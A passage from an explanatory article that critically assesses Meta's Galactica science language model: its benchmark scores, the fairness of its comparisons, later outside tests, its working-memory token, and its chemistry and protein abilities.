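MATH consists of competition problems without answer options, so guessing rarely works. The paper's abstract highlights a score of 20.4%, more than twice PaLM's, which Galactica achieved with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and five worked examples. With the working-memory token, it scored 16.6%. The paper's conclusion nevertheless credits the token with strong results on MATH, and *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats this. The claim is true in that 16.6% is also higher than PaLM's score, and Galactica achieved it without worked examples. But the results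 don't show that the token was a better way to reason than chain-of-thought prompting.

Galactica's 30-billion-parameter model also beat PaLM on MATH by either method, with an eighteenth of the parameters. Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on LaTeX text, did much better than both Galactica and PaLM, which suggests that mathematical training text mattered more than model size. Galactica also had a small advantage on MATH because the Khan Problems in its training data came from a practice collection released alongside the benchmark.

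The BIG-bench result is the most surprising because most of the tasks are not scientific. All the models received five examples, and the team had kept this prompt style out of the training corpus. Galactica's 48.7% is a weighted average, and its lead over OPT shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.7 if every task counts equally.

### Were the comparisons fair?

The medical results require the most caution because Galactica's corpus included the training sets of PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, and MedMCQA. Comparing it with the earlier record holders is reasonable, since they had also trained on the task. OPT and BLOOM scored 70.2% and 73.6% on PubMedQA even without this training. MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical licensing questions, is better evidence of medical knowledge because its training set was not in the corpus. Galactica scored 44.4% on it, almost level with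 the best fine-tuned model at 44.6%, although training on MedMCQA's exam questions may have helped.

On MMLU, Galactica's prompts contained no examples, while the other models' prompts contained five. That would normally put Galactica at a disadvantage, but its pre-training data included hundreds of thousands of questions and answers. It's unclear which had the larger effect.

Chinchilla was stronger overall, leading in 12 of the 19 MMLU subjects in the Galactica paper's main table and in all 37 in the appendix, often by a wide margin outside science. Galactica's average is about 55% if every subject counts equally. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, reports 67.6% for that model. Galactica did best in mathematical and graduate-level subjects, which its developers attribute to training mostly on papers. In two subjects, they also reported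 the 30-billion-parameter model's score because it was higher. In medical genetics, this turned a one-point deficit against Chinchilla into a one-point lead.

Some of the scores for OPT and BLOOM look wrong. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%. Both models scored 0% on jurisprudence and less than 7% on European history. The probability of getting all 108 jurisprudence questions wrong by guessing is

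(3/4)¹⁰⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

or about one in 30 trillion. The likeliest explanation is a problem with the format of the prompts or the scoring, though this is an inference and the paper doesn't discuss it.

Independent figures suggest that the problem made little difference overall. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists an MMLU score of 30.9% for BLOOM, while BLOOM's subject scores in the Galactica paper average about 28%. The same source lists scores of about 25% for OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters. Both families scored close to chance, so Galactica's lead over them is real but is weak evidence of how it compared with the best models of the time.

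Taylor and colleagues also checked whether MMLU questions had leaked into the training corpus. They removed every question that shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with the corpus and rescored the rest. The results barely changed. In US history, they removed more than half of the 204 questions, but the score only moved from 58.3% to 58.6%. The machine learning score fell by about two points, and the college mathematics score rose by about two. This kind of check can miss paraphrased questions.

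The team admits that they didn't separate the effect of the task examples from that of the scientific corpus, which would have required training a second model without the examples. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of Galactica's performance came from training on scientific text and how much from training on the task examples.

### What outside tests found

*SciEval* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested models on about 18,000 questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Galactica's 30-billion-parameter model averaged 55.0% on the main set, far above LLaMA-13B (37.0%) but only just above Vicuna-13B (53.9%), a version of LLaMA tuned on conversations, and well below GPT-4 (73.9%). Sun and colleagues conclude that training on a scientific corpus helps. But the test may slightly overstate Galactica's ability, because it includes 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, some of which were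 probably in the model's corpus. On physics calculations with four options, the model scored 22.5%, no better than guessing, and asking it to reason step by step lowered its score to 14.7%.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024), in the paper on their rival science model, *SciDFM*, tested the same Galactica model zero-shot and got lower scores: 58.8% on PubMedQA, 48.4% on MedMCQA and 8.7% on MATH. Meta's main figures are for a model four times as large, so these results don't contradict them. The set-up may also have put base models at a disadvantage. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 26.6% on PubMedQA and the instruction-tuned version 72.0%, probably more because the base version had trouble following the format than because it lacked the knowledge.

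Galactica's reported scores on GSM8K varied widely with the method of testing. *SciDFM* reports 13.7%, but Taylor told Lambert that the model scored about 48% zero-shot, and that at least one of 100 attempts was right in 98% of cases. He concluded that the model could solve the problems, but not reliably. That is plausible, although with 100 attempts at a short numerical answer, some correct answers could be lucky guesses.

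At the launch, the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge objected to Meta's claim that Galactica could "reason" and contrasted its good benchmark results with its failures in free use. The results differed because a multiple-choice question requires one choice among a few options, while an article needs dozens of correct statements in a row. The newsletter went too far in seeing an "absolute lack of reasoning". Galactica solved only a fifth of a set of competition problems, but it couldn't have done that by imitating scientific style.

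### How the scores have aged

Most of these benchmarks have since become too easy for the leading models. MMLU stopped being useful for telling them apart once they consistently scored above 90%, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH, and notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report neither score. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) calls GSM8K a "saturated legacy benchmark".

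Small models overtook Galactica too. In the *SciDFM* comparison, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B beat the 30-billion-parameter Galactica on all eight general science benchmarks. Scores on PubMedQA had improved much less by then. SciDFM, which had also trained on PubMedQA examples, scored 78.0%, barely above the 77.6% of Galactica's largest model.

### The working-memory token and later reasoning models

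DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, uses a device similar to Galactica's working-memory token. It also writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag before it answers. The developers trained both models to write out their reasoning this way, so users don't need to supply worked examples.

But the training was very different. Taylor told Lambert that Galactica's version was "just supervised learning", meaning that the model imitated the worked solutions in its four datasets. DeepSeek relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens those that reach the right answer. This taught R1 to write much longer reasoning and to check and correct itself, whereas Galactica became less reliable as its working grew longer.

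Galactica's makers also saw the token as a temporary measure. They expected models to eventually need a new architecture that could vary the amount of internal computation. Taylor later told Lambert that he was no longer sure this would be better than reasoning in written tokens, which R1 and similar models still do.

None of this shows that Galactica influenced DeepSeek. Researchers were already using chain-of-thought prompting and "scratchpads", where a model writes down intermediate results, and Taylor lists the working-memory token with them as one of several versions of the same idea. Galactica was an early example of pre-training on reasoning marked with special tokens, but later developers could easily have arrived at this approach without knowing the paper.

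## What did it learn about molecules and proteins?

Galactica could often turn the written notation for a molecule into its chemical name, and it could describe many proteins from their sequences. But it did poorly on simple facts about a molecule's structure, and its protein annotations were much worse when the training data contained no close relative of the protein. Later tests by other groups suggest similar limits in chemistry, although some used prompts that put the model at a disadvantage.

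### Turning molecules into text

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters. For example, this is glycine, the simplest amino acid:

C(C(=O)O)N

C stands for carbon, O for oxygen and N for nitrogen. The equals sign marks a double bond, and the brackets enclose side branches. The first carbon is bonded to the nitrogen at the end and to the second carbon, which carries both oxygens. SMILES usually leaves out hydrogen atoms because the rules of bonding imply them. Glycine has five, so its formula is C₂H₅NO₂.

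Neighboring atoms in a molecule can be far apart in the string. Glycine's nitrogen is bonded to the first carbon but comes nine characters after it. A molecule can also have several valid strings, and NCC(=O)O is another one for glycine.

Galactica splits glycine's string into ten tokens, one per character, and special tokens mark where the string starts and ends. Proteins and DNA have their own start and end markers, and each amino acid or DNA base is one token. The amino acid sequence of one type of human collagen, for instance, begins MIRLGAPQTL. The markers let users combine a molecule or protein with a question in English. Taylor and colleagues report tests on molecules and proteins but none on DNA.

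Much of Galactica's training data on molecules and proteins came from database pages that pair a structure with facts about it. A page from PubChem, a public chemistry database, gives a compound's SMILES string alongside its name and weight, so a model trained to predict the page's next token also gets practice inferring one from another. For proteins, the team put the sequence at the start of about half the documents and at the end of the rest, so that the model could learn to predict facts from a sequence and a sequence from facts.

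The team trained the model on only about 2 million of PubChem's 110 million compounds, chosen at random, and about 0.5 million of UniProt's 227 million proteins. They did this to avoid biasing it towards learning these sequences instead of ordinary language. They expected considerable gains from including more of them.

### How well did it do at chemistry?

The largest model was much better than the next largest at naming compounds, but not at most other chemistry tasks.

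| Test | Measure | 30 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming compounds | Correct | 15.4% | 39.2% |
| MoleculeNet, six tasks | ROC-AUC | 0.687 | 0.690 |
| Molecular weight | RMSE (lower is better) | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| Docking, PARP1 | R² | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Docking, F2 | R² | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Docking, KIT | R² | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Docking, ESR2 | R² | −0.19 | −0.56 |
| Docking, PGR | R² | −0.47 | −0.96 |

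In the naming test, the team gave Galactica the SMILES strings of 17,052 compounds and asked for their systematic names under the IUPAC rules. A program checked each answer by converting it back into a structure, so the wording didn't have to match exactly. The largest model got 39.2% right. Another 9.2% of its answers were not valid names, and the remaining half or so were valid names for the wrong compound. The result is still impressive, because the rules are complicated and the team had not set out to train the model on this task.

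MoleculeNet is a collection of drug-discovery datasets. Its tasks include predicting whether a compound will enter the brain from the blood or inhibit HIV. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one:

AUC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Galactica averaged 0.690, compared with 0.770 for Uni-Mol, a specialist model that uses the three-dimensional structure of molecules. Prompt pre-training included the MoleculeNet training sets, but they were a tiny part of Galactica's corpus. Uni-Mol also trained on ten times as many molecules, so its use of three-dimensional structure may not explain the whole gap.

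The published averages don't match the six individual scores, and the paper doesn't explain why. A simple average of the six gives 0.695 for the largest Galactica model and 0.795 for Uni-Mol, a wider gap than the published one. The 30-billion-parameter Galactica averages 0.700, slightly ahead of the largest.

Molecular weight should be the easiest of these properties, because it is just the sum of the weights of the atoms. For glycine:

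(2 × 12.011) + (5 × 1.008) + 14.007 + (2 × 15.999) ≈ 75.07

The largest model's error was about 87, more than the whole weight of a glycine molecule. This figure is the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (predicted − actual)²)

Squaring the errors gives large misses extra influence, so the typical error may have been smaller. The model was also prompted to give the number immediately, with no room to write out its working. Taylor and colleagues suggest the model might need data on more molecules. That might help, but an ordinary chemistry program can already calculate the weight exactly.

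A docking score is a computer estimate of how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein. The team measured Galactica's predictions of these scores with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was negative for two of the five proteins, ESR2 and PGR, so the model did worse on them than guessing the average would. Taylor and colleagues thought it might need geometric information for these two. This is plausible, since binding depends on how the shapes of the molecule and protein fit together.

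### Did it understand proteins or match them?

The team set aside several groups of proteins to test how well Galactica generalized beyond its training data. One group came from elephants and related mammals. The model had seen no proteins from these animals, but it may have seen nearly identical ones from other species.

Meta AI's researchers built a harder test from 51 proteins in CASP14, a contest in predicting protein structure. They also removed 167 proteins from the training data because their sequences were at least 50% identical to one of the 51, and used those 167 as a second test set.

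| Test set | Proteins | Perplexity | Keyword F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants and relatives | 109 | 3.1 | 54.5% |
| Random selection | 5,456 | 5.5 | 48.7% |
| Proteins similar to the CASP14 targets | 167 | 12.8 | 21.9% |
| CASP14 targets | 51 | 17.3 | – |

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next amino acid, and lower is better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i, and N is the number of tokens. Guessing evenly among the 20 common amino acids would give a perplexity of 20. On the CASP14 targets, the largest model scored 17.3, only slightly better than guessing, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 17.6. On the elephant group, perplexity fell from 12.5 with the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 3.1 with the largest.

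The keyword test asked for the labels that UniProt gives each protein, such as "cell membrane". F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's labels that were right, with recall R, the share of the true labels that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Scores on the elephant group again rose with model size, but scores on the proteins similar to the CASP14 targets stopped improving at 30 billion parameters.

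This pattern suggests that Galactica mostly matched new proteins to similar ones it had already seen. Taylor and colleagues likewise propose that the model learned an implicit measure of sequence similarity. In one of their examples, the 30-billion-parameter model gave all 23 correct keywords for an elephant protein, but its training data included the horse version, which was 91.8% identical. In another, the largest model reproduced the official description of a rock hyrax protein word for word. The closest match in its training data was a pygmy hippopotamus protein with 83% similarity.

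Scores for written descriptions fit this explanation less well. The largest model scored 0.252 on both the proteins similar to the CASP14 targets and the random selection. But the measure, ROUGE-L, is based on shared wording, so a description can gain points for standard phrases even if it gets the protein's function wrong.

Matching by similarity can still be useful. Biologists already use search tools such as BLAST to find a new protein's relatives and infer its function from theirs. Taylor and colleagues suggest that language models could be an alternative, but they don't report how well BLAST would have done on their tests, so it's unclear whether Galactica offered any advantage beyond writing its answer in English.

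Despite training on many protein sequences, the model also did poorly on a separate test about amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It scored 21% on questions about the names, structures and properties of the 20 common amino acids, compared with 14% for GPT-3.

### What the attention patterns show

Taylor and colleagues argue that Galactica used a compound's actual structure when naming it. Their evidence comes from attention, the mechanism that a Transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. In simplified form, each attention step calculates

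output = Σ_j a_j v_j

where a_j is the weight on token j and v_j is the information taken from it. The weights add up to 1. When the model was about to write "amino" in a compound's name, most of the weight on the molecule fell on the nitrogen group. For "thiazole", a ring containing sulphur, it fell on the sulphur atom.

Taylor told Lambert that this amazed him because the team had not trained the model to do it. He also saw it as a rebuttal to critics who called Galactica ungrounded.

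The patterns suggest that the model used relevant parts of the string, but not how it used them. A large weight can have little effect if the information it carries is unimportant, and later layers may change or discard the result. The model could also have produced the pattern by learning to associate the letter N with the word "amino", without any wider grasp of the molecule. A stronger test would change one atom at a time and check whether the right part of the name changed. The paper reports no such test and illustrates the naming pattern with a single compound.

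The naming score is better evidence than the attention patterns. A model could hardly name 39% of more than 17,000 compounds correctly without extracting a good deal of structural information from their SMILES strings. But this grounding is narrow, and it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, which was about false prose and invented references. The team also looked for meaningful attention patterns in proteins and found none.

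Taylor and colleagues warn against concluding that text is all a model needs, because geometry is fundamental to chemistry and Galactica "has no notion of geometry". For example, it never received the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms.

### Later chemistry tests

*What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared five models on eight tasks, with 100 test items for each dataset. The 30-billion-parameter Galactica tied for last overall with Llama 2 13B Chat. It scored zero on all four tests of converting between names, formulas and SMILES. GPT-4's best score on these tests was only 11.8%, and none of the language models correctly named any molecule from its SMILES string.

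That zero is hard to square with the 15.4% that Meta reported for the same model. If the true rate were 15.4%, the probability of getting 100 compounds wrong in a row would be

(1 − 0.154)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 18 million. The difference probably comes from the testing methods. Guo and colleagues told every model to act as an expert chemist, while Meta's prompt imitated a PubChem page. They also required an exact match with the reference name, while Meta accepted any name that led to the right structure.

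The prompt may also explain why Galactica was right only 1% to 10% of the time on yes/no questions about chemical properties. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and a model that always answered yes or no could score this low only by consistently choosing the wrong answer, in which case reversing its answers would make it right at least 90% of the time. Most of Galactica's responses were therefore probably not a usable yes or no.

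Galactica learned to write valid SMILES strings much better than it learned to predict the products of chemical reactions. It predicted the correct product only 3.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% for GPT-4. But only 5.2% of its answers were invalid SMILES, the lowest share of any model tested.

### Was it a good starting point for chemistry models?

In *LlaSMol*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested how much chemistry four open models could learn from further training on 3.3 million examples covering 14 tasks. The table shows the results for converting between SMILES and systematic names.

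| Model | SMILES to name, before | SMILES to name, after | Name to SMILES, before | Name to SMILES, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica 6.7B | 0.0% | 18.3% | 9.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.9% | 0.0% | 46.6% |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 49.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 70.1% |

Before this training, Galactica was the only one of the four models that could convert any names into the correct SMILES strings. It also beat GPT-4, which scored 3.3%. After training, it still beat both Llama models on most tasks, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that pre-training on chemistry documents helps. But Mistral, a general-purpose model, overtook it by a wide margin. Pre-training on scientific text therefore helped, but less than starting from a better general model.

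Some of Galactica's other scores in this study look better than they are. Even before the extra training, it scored 96.7% on predicting whether a compound inhibits HIV. But Guo and colleagues report that only about 3.5% of the compounds in the full HIV dataset are positive, so always answering "no" would score about the same.

Yu and colleagues' results support Galactica's use of SMILES. They also tried SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string represents a valid molecule. It slightly reduced the number of invalid answers, but Mistral's score for turning names into structures fell from 70.1% to 47.7%. Like Galactica's team, Yu and colleagues put markers around the molecules in their training data.

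### Can language models learn to read SMILES?

Jang, Kim and Ahn (2025) tested more basic skills in *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing*, using questions whose answers a standard chemistry program can calculate from a molecule's SMILES string. Galactica and GPT-4o received five worked examples in the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B was further trained on 250,000 examples of the tasks.

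| Task | Galactica 6.7B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a chemical group is present | 50.0% | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Count rings of a given size | 7.3% | 59.6% | 87.1% |
| Measure the longest carbon chain | 15.1% | 28.6% | 98.5% |
| Rewrite the string in standard form | 0.0% | 10.8% | 94.6% |
| Join two fragments | 0.5% | 19.3% | 90.1% |

A version of Galactica with an eighteenth of the largest version's parameters did no better than chance at identifying chemical groups, which weakens the case that Galactica's attention to such groups reflected a general understanding of structure. The largest version may have done better, since it was nearly four times as accurate as the smaller one at naming compounds in Meta's own test.

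The trained Llama model shows that a language model of this size can learn to read SMILES well. Jang and colleagues argue that common training tasks, such as filling in missing tokens or translating between molecules and descriptions, teach structure too indirectly. Galactica's training was similarly indirect, since it learned from whatever appeared next to each string on the database pages.

Another approach is to give the model the molecule's structure directly, as a graph of atoms and bonds. *LLaMo* (2024) describes a molecular assistant that does this. Its developers built the specialist version on the 1.3-billion-parameter Galactica to compare it fairly with MolCA, an earlier system that also combines text with molecular graphs.
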